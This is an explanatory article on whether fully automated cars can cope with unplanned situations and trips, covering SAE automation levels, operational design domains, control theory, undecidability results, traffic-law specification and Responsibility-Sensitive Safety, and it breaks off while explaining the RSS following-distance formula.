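# Can fully automated cars handle situations and trips nobody planned for?

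## What "fully automated" and "unprogrammed" driving mean

A fully automated car uses its own hardware and software to steer, brake and accelerate, with nobody in the driver's seat supervising. Experimenters steered cars by radio in the 1920s, and starting in the 1980s, universities, carmakers and American military agencies built or paid for research vehicles that drove themselves. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became the first company to offer driverless taxi rides to the public, within a limited area. By late 2026 Waymo and a few rivals were carrying passengers this way in more than a dozen American cities.

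Two doubts about fully automated cars have persisted. The first is whether a program can be ready for situations on the road that no engineer listed in advance. The second is what the car should do when someone gets in without a destination, as people sometimes do, and the answer isn't obvious. People tend to express both doubts by saying that real driving is open-ended, or "unprogrammed". That word covers several quite different things, and a car can handle one of them well and another very badly.

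### Three layers of driving

Traffic researchers split driving into three layers, roughly by time scale. At the strategic layer, the driver decides where to go, when, and by which route, and such a decision may hold for an hour. At the tactical layer, the driver chooses manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake a cyclist now or after the bend, or which gap to take at a roundabout. These choices last seconds. At the operational layer, the driver steers and uses the pedals to carry out the chosen manoeuvre, making corrections many times a second.

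SAE International, an engineering body whose vocabulary most regulators have adopted, counts only the tactical and operational layers as the driving task, not the choice of destination. A human taxi driver who gets an address from the passenger still does all of the driving, and so does a car whose passenger typed the address into an app. A car can therefore be fully automated by the standard definition and have no way to decide where to go. An automated car might never choose the coast road just for the view, but the definition leaves that choice to people.

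### Levels and domains

SAE's standard, J3016, sorts systems into six levels by what the human still has to do. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. Both levels are driver assistance, so the human must watch the road and remains responsible. Product names are a poor guide to a system's level. For example, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system.

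Engineers call a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system. It performs the whole driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may still need the person in the driver's seat to take over. If a Level 4 system cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help, but it only has to drive under a limited set of conditions. A Level 5 system has no such limits and can drive wherever a human could reasonably drive.

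Because that last definition includes the word "reasonably", a Level 5 car doesn't have to handle a blizzard that keeps every sensible driver at home. The standard is a competent human driver, who also meets situations that driving lessons didn't cover.

The limited set of conditions is called the operational design domain. California's regulations define it as the domain "in which an automated function or system is designed to properly operate", with limits that include geographic area, roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the company filed with the state in August, includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours. It also includes rain and fog, in which the software tends to drive more slowly. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice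 has built up widely on the roadway, and limits operation to a mapped area. If the car meets conditions outside these limits, the system should be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition.

Domains can be far narrower. In November, the permit table of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) still listed a Mercedes-Benz system for use on certain freeways and highways, in daytime, at up to 40 miles per hour, but not on flooded highways or in snowstorms, heavy smoke, dust or fog. Mercedes had by then taken the feature out of its cars. Both systems count as automated driving systems, so readers learn almost nothing from the word "automated" alone about where and in what conditions either can drive.

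A domain can also change over time. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The freeways in the August filing were therefore unavailable three months later. Waymo also reserves the right to shrink its domain for certain hours, weather or road features. Officials can act at even shorter notice by closing an area to driverless cars during a public safety incident, and any already inside must leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

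A domain lists kinds of condition, such as road type and weather, but hardly ever lists events, so something nobody had in mind can happen on a dry freeway at noon that meets every condition on the list. Some limits of a domain are also much harder to detect than others. A car can easily detect a boundary on a map because it knows its own position. To follow a limit such as "No driving in lanes closed for construction", it has to interpret cones, signs and workers correctly, and if it misreads them, it may leave the conditions its designers intended without detecting that it has.

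### Rules, learned components and end-to-end models

A controller turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Programmers can build one in several ways, and much of the confusion about "unprogrammed" driving comes from picturing only the oldest way.

An example of a hand-written rule is that the car must stop before the line if the traffic light ahead is red. Somebody anticipated red lights, decided what the car should do, and wrote it in code that other engineers can read and check. The rule applies only to red lights. If the light is dark after a power cut, either another rule covers dark lights or the program falls back on some default.

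Nobody can write a usable rule of this sort for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Instead, engineers collect a great many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output matches the marks. The resulting learned component will often detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume that appears in none of the images and that no one programmed it to recognize, because the shape and movement still resemble those of other pedestrians. But it may also miss the pedestrian, and inspecting the numbers is unlikely to reveal beforehand which costumes will cause this.

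An end-to-end model extends the same method to the whole chain. It takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory, which is a path with speeds for the next few seconds. Engineers train the model on recorded driving, simulated driving, or both, and don't need to program a separate step for finding lanes or cyclists.

Real systems mix these. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevailing design as a chain of modules running from sensing through perception and planning to control, with learned components taking over more and more of the perception and planning. Engineers can test and replace one module without retesting the whole car, provided each module meets its specification, which states what it must and must not do precisely enough to judge its behaviour. A single AI-only system has no separate modules to test in this way.

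Waymo has moved only partway toward end-to-end driving. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the industry once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and argues for fewer, larger models. It also argues against pure end-to-end driving, because people cannot easily find out how such a system reaches a decision. In Waymo's cars, a learned model proposes trajectories, and a separate safety system, itself partly learned, checks each one to enforce physical limits and traffic law. Waymo is recommending its own product, but its design shows that a car can combine learning with explicit rules.

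Ullrich and colleagues conclude that decision-making in automated cars has to move away from "if this, then that" rules. They compare two scenes with about the same stretch of free road in front of the car. On a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, the car can use the free lane. On a city street, there is a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other. Lessons have just ended, so children may step out from between the parked cars, and even the legal speed may be too fast. A programmer could write a rule for that street, but would then need an exception for school holidays and another for the day of the summer fair. Ullrich and colleagues add that human drivers are still better at weighing such details together, so the problems with rules don't prove that the learned systems meant to replace them already work.

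Software may therefore be able to handle a situation nobody programmed it for, but the worry is that it may give no sign when it is guessing. A rule-based program can at least detect that none of its rules applies, whereas an end-to-end model produces a trajectory for any images, familiar or bizarre. Unless engineers add a separate check, nothing marks the trajectories for bizarre images as guesses.

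### What "unprogrammed" can refer to

"Unprogrammed" sometimes describes a situation for which nobody wrote a rule. Learned components routinely handle such situations, as the carnival costume example suggests. Novel situations, meaning those of a kind that doesn't appear in the specification, the training data or the tests, are harder to handle.

An incident on Interstate 280 near San Francisco on 6 November 2026 comes close to an unprogrammed situation. Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, describes how two Highway Patrol cars slowed traffic so that a crew could clear debris. The human drivers stayed behind the patrol cars, but a driverless Waymo car moved into the passing lane and tried to get by, until an officer blocked it. The car was inside its territory and on an ordinary trip, but it misinterpreted the scene. Billy Riggs, a professor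 at the University of San Francisco quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), said that automated vehicles can identify everything on the roadway and many times still miss the context. We can't tell from a bystander's video whether the situation was strictly novel. Waymo may well have had such traffic breaks in its training data or tests, in which case the car failed at something its makers had foreseen.

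"Unprogrammed" can also mean driving anywhere, with no boundary set in advance. A car might handle every unexpected situation on the streets of Los Angeles and still not meet this definition. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Waymo's riders in the city could not take a driverless car to or from the international airport, and that the company was still in talks with airport officials. That boundary has at least as much to do with permission as with skill. The exclusion of snow and ice is more plainly about skill (or about what Waymo has so far been able to validate). Either limit can prevent a trip, but they call for different remedies.

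The remaining sense concerns the trip itself. Undirected travel is travel for its own sake, with no destination or only an incidental one, such as a drive to calm a baby or look at the autumn leaves. If a passenger asked a driverless taxi to wander for an hour, a few lines of code could make it turn at random at each junction while staying inside its domain, using only manoeuvres it performs on ordinary trips. Tesla's supervised software can already drive with no destination entered. However, the wandering taxi could still meet the same patrol cars on the same freeway, and having no destination would make little difference to how well it handled them.

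These senses affect different layers of driving. Undirected travel leaves strategic decisions open. Novel situations mostly make tactical decisions harder, though an unfamiliar road surface can also make operational control harder. Unbounded territory affects all three layers, because new places bring new routes, local driving customs, and different surfaces and weather. The senses can also overlap, since a drive taken on a whim may lead to roads the car has never driven, where it may well meet novel situations.

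### Where deployment stood in late 2026

Waymo ran the largest driverless service in the United States. The Los Angeles Times counted 15 cities at the start of November, while WFTV, relaying a CNN report, counted 13 operating areas, probably because they grouped neighbouring cities differently. The Los Angeles area alone covered 210 square miles before that month's extension. In August, California cleared the company to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties (Electrek, 2026). Waymo's most northerly service area was Denver, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). City-street rides continued during the freeway suspension.

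Tesla's driverless taxis served riders only in Texas and Florida. Texas Public Radio found that the number of autonomous vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November, although registration does not show how many were on the road on a given day. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) counted 34 cars for the entire service area on Tesla's Houston map. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not specify whether the figure includes miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

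Tesla also used the name "Robotaxi" in the San Francisco Bay Area, but there a person sat in the driver's seat. An official of the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, said in March that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", and Electrek likens the company's permit to a limousine operator's. Zoox, an Amazon company that builds its own vehicle for its taxi service, had begun paid rides in Las Vegas over the summer, while its San Francisco rides remained free, according to the newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. By 2025, Baidu and other companies had opened driverless taxi services in Chinese cities, also limited to set areas.

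Driver assistance covers far more road. Tesla allows its supervised system on practically any road. Ford's hands-free system works on about 130,000 miles of divided highway in the United States, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would extend its own from 400,000 to 750,000 miles of road. These systems can cover so much road because a human driver has to deal with whatever the software cannot.

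No company offered a Level 5 system. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can take over, but that alone does not make it Level 5. The level also depends on the domain, and in November the Cybercab carried the public only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 12 December. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reported that Tesla had also begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, with deliveries planned for December, at first mainly in Austin.

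## The argument that no controller can anticipate every circumstance

The doubt about situations that no engineer listed can be put as a short argument. People rarely spell it out, but most versions come down to these five steps:

1. Nobody can list the circumstances of open roads in advance.
2. A controller acts well only in circumstances its makers anticipated.
3. So some circumstances will defeat it.
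4. A safe driver must handle every circumstance.
5. So fully automated driving cannot be safe.

The argument is weakest where it concludes that a car will handle a situation badly because nobody anticipated it, and where it requires a safe driver to handle everything. Its premise that no controller can anticipate every circumstance is much harder to fault.

### Whether anyone can list the circumstances

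Safety engineers mostly accept that no controller can anticipate every circumstance. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that developers of a motorway system can work out with high confidence which conditions and objects their car will typically meet, but that "literally anything physically possible can happen in reality". Any division they make between relevant and irrelevant things will therefore be wrong in some cases, and there will always be situations, however improbable, in which nobody has tested the car. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) reaches a similar view using the example of a single intersection. An engineer can describe the intersection by its lanes, signs, lights and road users, but a camera also picks up low sun, wet paint and reflections in shop windows, and it is practically impossible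 to determine every property that might affect the software.

The difficulty is older than automated cars. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called it the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). He wanted a program to work out what to do by logical deduction, so he needed sentences stating when an action succeeds. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. A programmer can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements", so no finite list of conditions guarantees that the action will succeed.

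McCarthy illustrated this with the puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that seats two. He imagined giving it to someone who suggests walking to a bridge instead. Told that there is no bridge, the man suggests a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. These objections are silly, but the wording of the puzzle doesn't exclude them.

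Driving rules have the same weakness. A rule to proceed when the light is green and the junction is clear gives the wrong result if a police officer is holding up a hand or the bridge beyond the junction has collapsed.

People face the same problem and still row across rivers, and McCarthy proposed a way for programs to act sensibly despite it. A program should treat a boat as usable unless something prevents its use, and should assume that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If those facts don't imply an obstacle, such as a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat is usable. If someone then adds that the boat leaks, the program withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary deduction doesn't allow this, because adding a premise cannot remove a conclusion that already followed. McCarthy acknowledged that the program's conclusion is a conjecture, which is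 correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

*AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to cars, using common-sense driving rules written in a logic language that allows such defaults. For instance, if an object suddenly enters the lane, the car should change lanes if possible and otherwise brake. The system decided correctly in the scenarios the paper reports, but its developers wrote the rules and assembled the tests, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle situations they had not imagined. Default reasoning can also be dangerous in a car. A program that assumes a hazard is absent when it has no evidence of one will treat an icy road as ice-free if the sensors miss the ice.

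### Counting the combinations

Counting possible scenes also supports the claim. Suppose engineers describe every scene by 40 yes/no features, such as whether it is raining, whether there is a cyclist ahead and whether a lane is closed. That gives 2 to the power of 40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A company that simulated a billion of them a day would need three years to run each one once. With 60 features, it would need about three million years. Faster computers help little because each extra feature doubles the work, so a thousandfold speed-up allows only ten more features in the same time. Yes/no features also omit details that matter, such as how far away the cyclist is.

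These figures are correct counts of scenes, but a controller only needs to distinguish scenes that require different behaviour. Suppose 25 of the 40 features make no difference to what the car should do. The other 15 give 32,768 combinations, which the same company could simulate in under three seconds. The hard part is knowing which 25 to ignore. The colour of a parked van is irrelevant unless it helps to identify the van as an ambulance. The date is irrelevant on most streets, but it matters outside the school in Ullrich and colleagues' example.

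In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ross Ashby worked out the general relation between the number of disturbances and the number of responses needed to control them. Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things, and Ashby described its central problem as a game played on a grid of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row, the regulator then chooses a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In one of his exercises, a car's back wheels are skidding. The tail can slide left or right, and the driver can steer left or right. A driver who could only steer left would recover from one skid and spin in the other, so two disturbances need two responses.

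Ashby called the general result the law of requisite variety. Suppose no response ever produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. If we measure the variety of each on a logarithmic scale, the law becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

This appears to be a serious problem for automated cars. Forty yes/no features amount to 40 bits of variety. A controller with 1,024 distinct manoeuvres has 10 bits, so at least 30 bits would remain in the outcomes. That is about a billion different outcomes, when the passenger wants only to arrive unhurt.

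However, the calculation depends on the supposition that no response produces the same outcome twice, and Ashby himself pointed out that when outcomes do repeat, the regulator need not change its move with every change in the disturbance. In driving they repeat constantly. Braking to a halt has the same result in front of a sofa, a mattress or a fallen branch. Ashby extended the law to cover this. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the regulator gets log *k* for free:

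V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log *k* − V(responses).

If each manoeuvre leads to the same outcome in about a billion of the combinations, log *k* is 30 bits. The minimum is then 40 − 30 − 10 = 0, so the law no longer rules out complete control. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, write that people often cite a stronger version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They warn that this version does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complex environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

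So the law requires the regulator to match its response to the disturbance, but it doesn't require a separate manoeuvre for every scene. For a car, choosing the right response is probably harder than having enough responses available. A driver does nearly everything by steering, braking and accelerating, but has to tell apart scenes that look alike and need different responses.

### Whether acting well requires anticipation

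Engineers could prepare a car for a sofa on a motorway by designing its software to respond to anything solid in the lane. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, detects a sofa much as it detects a boulder, and the software can brake or change lanes without classifying the object. Engineers could also train the software to recognise sofas from pictures, but that would not help much with other unexpected objects, such as wardrobes and paddling pools. A car may even respond acceptably without detecting the sofa. If the traffic ahead slows down for it, a car that keeps its distance will slow down too.

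The claim that a controller acts well only in circumstances its makers anticipated can therefore be read in two ways. If "anticipated" means "anticipated by name", the claim is false, as the sofa shows. If it also covers general properties and precautions, the claim is much more plausible, but then a circumstance need not defeat the controller just because nobody listed it. The argument seems to work only because "anticipated" changes meaning between the first step and the second.

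Properties also have gaps, however. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024) describes an automated car following another on a highway at a distance that is safe according to its formula. The car in front comes up to a broken-down truck, does not brake, and changes lanes at the last moment. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, two seconds (about 56 metres) apart, and the truck becomes visible only as the front car swerves. If the automated car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 69 metres to stop. Unless it can swerve too, it hits the truck at nearly 50 km/h. Its following distance was safe only while the other car stayed in front of it. Engineers could add this case to the software, but *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* argues that adding cases is not enough by itself, because new circumstances keep arising.

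A thin sheet of water over a washed-out road is a harder case. The property that worked for the sofa fails here because nothing solid is in the lane. The surface is flat and may look the same as two centimetres of rain on sound asphalt. Engineers could try a stricter property and have the car stop whenever it cannot confirm that there is road under the water, but then it may stop at every puddle.

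Something similar happened in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car drove at reduced speed into standing water on a flooded road (The Next Web, 2026). The water swept it into a creek (SFist, *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

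So the software could detect a possible flood, and the car could still drive into it. Floods are a familiar danger in Texas, and anyone listing road hazards would include them. The makers can anticipate a circumstance and its properties and still get the response wrong.

The opposite error is also possible. SFist pointed to a video of an earlier Waymo car that had stopped in traffic over a small puddle, and guessed that the newer software had overcompensated. Unless the car can judge the depth of the water, any change that makes it stop for more floods will probably also make it stop for more puddles. Waymo's first response largely avoided this problem by keeping the cars away from places that might flood. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported in May that the company had tightened its weather restrictions, and that all the affected cars had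 received an interim update while the full remedy was still in development.

More accurately, a controller acts well in a circumstance nobody listed only if the circumstance resembles, in the respects that matter, something its makers prepared for, or if some general precaution happens to cover it. This still implies that the controller will fail in some circumstances. But these are far fewer than the circumstances nobody thought of, and they include some that everyone anticipated, such as floods.

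### Whether a safe driver must handle everything

Jennifer Sensiba argues in CleanTechnica's *True Level 5 Autonomy Isn't Possible, & Nobody Really Even Wants That* that human drivers do not handle every circumstance either. People are good at what they do often, so Canadians drive through deep snow, while a few centimetres of it cause serious crashes in Phoenix. They are at their worst when a situation is rare, the stakes are high and there is no time to think, as when a strange object appears on a motorway. She concludes that good drivers know their limits, and that a good automated car would have limits too. SAE's definition of Level 5 already allows for some limits by including the word "reasonably".

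Even a perfect driver could not handle every situation safely. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one in which a collision eventually occurs whatever the vehicle does from then on. In a textbook passage, *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle gives the example of a robotic car travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, where no software can prevent a crash. The set of such states grows quickly with speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h, excluding reaction time.

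Often the driver could have avoided getting into such a state, so the concept doesn't excuse every crash. If a child steps out from behind a parked van eight metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h cannot stop in time, but a car at 20 km/h, with half a second to react, stops in about five metres. Whether the car can stop depends on the speed the driver chose before the child was visible. But some of these states arise without the driver doing anything to cause them. A car waiting at a red light is already in one if it has a barrier on one side, traffic on the other and a truck with failed brakes coming up behind.

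Fraichard explains in the magazine ERCIM News that his group could design strategies that guarantee a car never enters an inevitable collision state, if the car has an accurate model of the future. Real cars have no such model, and both substitutes have serious drawbacks. One is to allow for every position that each road user could reach. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and within 15 metres after five. With a few people on the pavement, these circles soon cover the road and leave no safe path. The other substitute is to assign probabilities to where people will go. This gives the car room to move, but it can only minimise the risk of a collision.

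Work on robots shows the same trade-off. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note that a robot that avoids every inevitable collision state in a crowd has to stop and wait too often. They therefore let it proceed if the estimated probability of a collision is below a chosen level. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* approximates the set of states from which a robot can stay safe. It reports that ensuring safety forever is not possible in general, although its method does so in two special cases.

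Fraichard's view is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." His example is passive motion safety, which guarantees that the car will be at rest if a collision happens. A car can offer this even with a limited view and no knowledge of what others will do, and if everything moving on the road kept the same guarantee, there would be no collisions. But being at rest is not always the safest state. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may keep the guarantee and still cause a pile-up. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* gives an off-road example, in which a vehicle detects an obstacle while climbing a slope. It may be more reasonable to hit the obstacle and stop later, where the terrain allows, as expert drivers sometimes do.

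The argument about unlisted circumstances therefore works well against the claim that an automated car never fails, which a single counterexample refutes, but it has little force against the claim that a car fails rarely enough. To refute that, a critic would need to know how often rare situations occur and how the resulting crash rates compare with those of human drivers, and neither follows from a list being incomplete. Some engineers still demand something close to perfection. Ullrich and colleagues, for example, write that when a highly automated car uses AI components, either these must never make errors or a monitor must detect the errors and prevent catastrophe. But a monitor can also miss errors, so in practice their condition also amounts to a low rate of failure.

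Humans fail too, but automated cars can fail differently. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time. When a fleet runs the same software, every car has the same flaws, and a storm can expose one in many cars in a single afternoon. A fix can spread through the fleet just as fast, which driver training cannot do. Automated cars can also fail where a sober, attentive person would have had no difficulty, and people may reasonably mind those failures more, even if there are fewer crashes overall. And Sensiba's good driver slows down or pulls over when she can't handle the conditions, while software may give no sign that its output is unreliable. These are reasons to require more of automated cars than beating the human average, but not to require that they never fail.

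### What the undecidability results rule out

Computer science has theorems proving that certain problems have no general solution, and someone might use them to repair the argument. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves one of them, and a teaching handout, *Rice's Theorem* (Rogaway, 2005), restates it for programs. If a property depends only on which inputs a program accepts, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. The same holds for properties of a program's outputs, such as never commanding full acceleration while the brake lights of the car ahead are on. So nobody can build a checker that can correctly tell, for every possible driving program, whether it has such a property.

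But a manufacturer needs to certify only one program, not check every possible program, and it can write that program so that the important properties are easy to prove. For example, if the last piece of code before the motor reduces any speed command above 50 km/h to 50, engineers can prove that the software never commands a higher speed, whatever the neural network upstream produces. Rice's theorem also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. For a computer with a fixed amount of memory, an exhaustive check is possible in principle, although it would take far too long to be practical. A more serious obstacle to proving that a car drives safely is that nobody has written down exactly what "safely" requires (the semantic gap).

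The other result is closer to what a car does. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) covers agents that plan over an infinite or indefinite period with only probabilistic information about the state of the world. No algorithm can always determine whether such an agent has a plan that does at least as well as a given target. It follows that no algorithm can always find the best plan and prove that it is the best.

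A car has incomplete information, since it cannot see behind a parked van, for example. But it doesn't have to plan over an indefinite period. It can plan a few seconds ahead and then plan again. With a fixed number of steps and a finite set of manoeuvres, a computer could in principle compare all the plans. In practice there are too many, since ten manoeuvres at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences, even before the plan takes account of what the car will see on the way. Designers therefore use approximations, which can go wrong, but the theorem is not about this limit on computing time.

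Both results show that no single method works for all cases, including contrived ones. Neither shows that a particular car will drive badly on the roads it uses. Human drivers do not compute optimal plans either, and no one has certified that their brains can handle every case. If the theorems ruled out an adequate automated driver, the same reasoning would seem to rule out adequate human drivers too.

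### The conclusion that survives

Without the demand for perfection, the argument supports the weaker claim that a fleet that drives on open roads for long enough will meet circumstances its makers did not prepare for, and will handle some of them badly. This holds even if preparation is understood broadly to include general properties and precautions. No list, test programme or proof completed before launch can eliminate such failures.

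*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that developers can reduce the risk that comes from an open world but never eliminate it, so they need to monitor their cars diligently in the field. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) goes further and makes this part of the definition of safety. Society used to rely on human drivers to handle the unexpected, and without a driver someone else has to. The paper treats gaps in the requirements as inevitable, so makers have to look for them and keep updating the software throughout the vehicle's life. By this definition, a car that passed every test at launch would not count as safe if its maker had stopped monitoring it.

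Anyone who concludes that fully automated driving cannot be safe needs evidence from roads and tests to show that the remaining failures are too frequent or too severe.

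## What can and cannot be written down about correct driving

People can count an automated car's failures only if they can say what the car should have done. A car that hits a cyclist in clear daylight has plainly failed, but it is harder to judge one that waits twenty minutes behind a broken-down van because passing would mean crossing a solid line. The waiting car has obeyed the road marking, yet few drivers stuck behind it would call that good driving.

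### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term semantic gap for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. People fill such gaps for each other without noticing. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, a goal that is only partly defined, so human drivers supply the missing details on the way. Nobody has to tell them not to pass a queue on the hard shoulder. The developers of an automated car have to provide for such details, in code or through training.

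Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The first is the complexity of the surroundings, since city streets contain people and vehicles of many sizes and speeds and keep changing, partly because people will behave differently once automated cars are common. The second is the complexity of the car, which combines several kinds of sensor, each with its own weaknesses, and software whose decisions even its developers may be unable to predict. The third is that the car takes over decisions that used to depend on a person's interpretation, ethical judgement and sense of what the law allows. If there is no backup driver, the specification has to cover what the car should do even when no option is completely safe.

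Developers can narrow the gap by limiting a car to a mapped area, restricting machine learning to a few well-defined jobs, or having the car stop at the roadside when a situation is ambiguous. Each measure either requires extra components or restricts what the car can do. A later paper, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), examines the arguments developers give for the safety of AI-based systems and where the uncertainty in those arguments comes from. Burton and colleagues propose additions to the conventional methods, but claim only that these may go some way towards the level of assurance that older safety-critical systems have.

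### Traffic law as a specification

Traffic law tells human drivers what to do, but it is written for people to interpret and is too imprecise to serve as a specification for automated cars. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, would leave it just as imprecise.

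Under the Code's rule on double white lines, for example, a driver must not cross if the nearer line is solid. The exceptions are that a driver may cross, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. An automated car that comes up behind a stopped delivery van blocking the lane may therefore cross the line only if it needs to and the road is clear.

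The van is stationary, but so is a van waiting at a red light, which cars shouldn't overtake. The program has to tell the two apart, perhaps from hazard lights or from how long the van has stood there, neither of which is in the rule. It also has to decide whether crossing is necessary, since the car could wait if the driver will be back in ten seconds. And it has to decide how much empty road counts as clear, which depends on how fast oncoming traffic might be going. If a fallen tree blocks the lane instead, the exception for stationary vehicles doesn't apply, yet most drivers would carefully go round.

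Waiting isn't always safe either. Burton and colleagues discuss much the same case and note that other drivers may not expect a car to follow the rule, so a car that stops could cause a rear-end collision.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why better drafting would not remove such questions. His example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park, which plainly covers cars and buses, but people can disagree about whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of general rules and gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, which is close to McCarthy's qualification problem. They also haven't decided what they want in cases they never thought about. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but may never have considered whether the children's pleasure is worth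 a little noise.

The worse problem for programmers is probably that nobody has decided how long a delay justifies crossing the line. Better sensors can't solve this, though they could give the car more facts about the van.

Other words in traffic law are vague on purpose. Drivers owe other people "reasonable care", and what counts as reasonable changes with society and court decisions. A German rule requires a driver who moves left to overtake not to endanger anyone following. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that translated this rule into formal logic, which required the researchers to choose their own precise definition of "endangered". Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, criticise such direct translations because the assumptions end up hidden in the formulas, where they are hard to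 find and challenge. They also note that leaving terms undefined lets the law develop but creates uncertainty.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can instead openly choose a precise meaning for the vague words, and then prove that a car keeps to it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did this at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of reasonable care that specifies which bad behaviour by other road users a driver should reasonably be ready for.

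RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

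If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards.
- b_f is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

The formula covers the case where the front car brakes as hard as anyone expects while the rear car keeps speeding up for the time ρ it takes to respond. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it responds, the next term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last term is the front car's braking distance.

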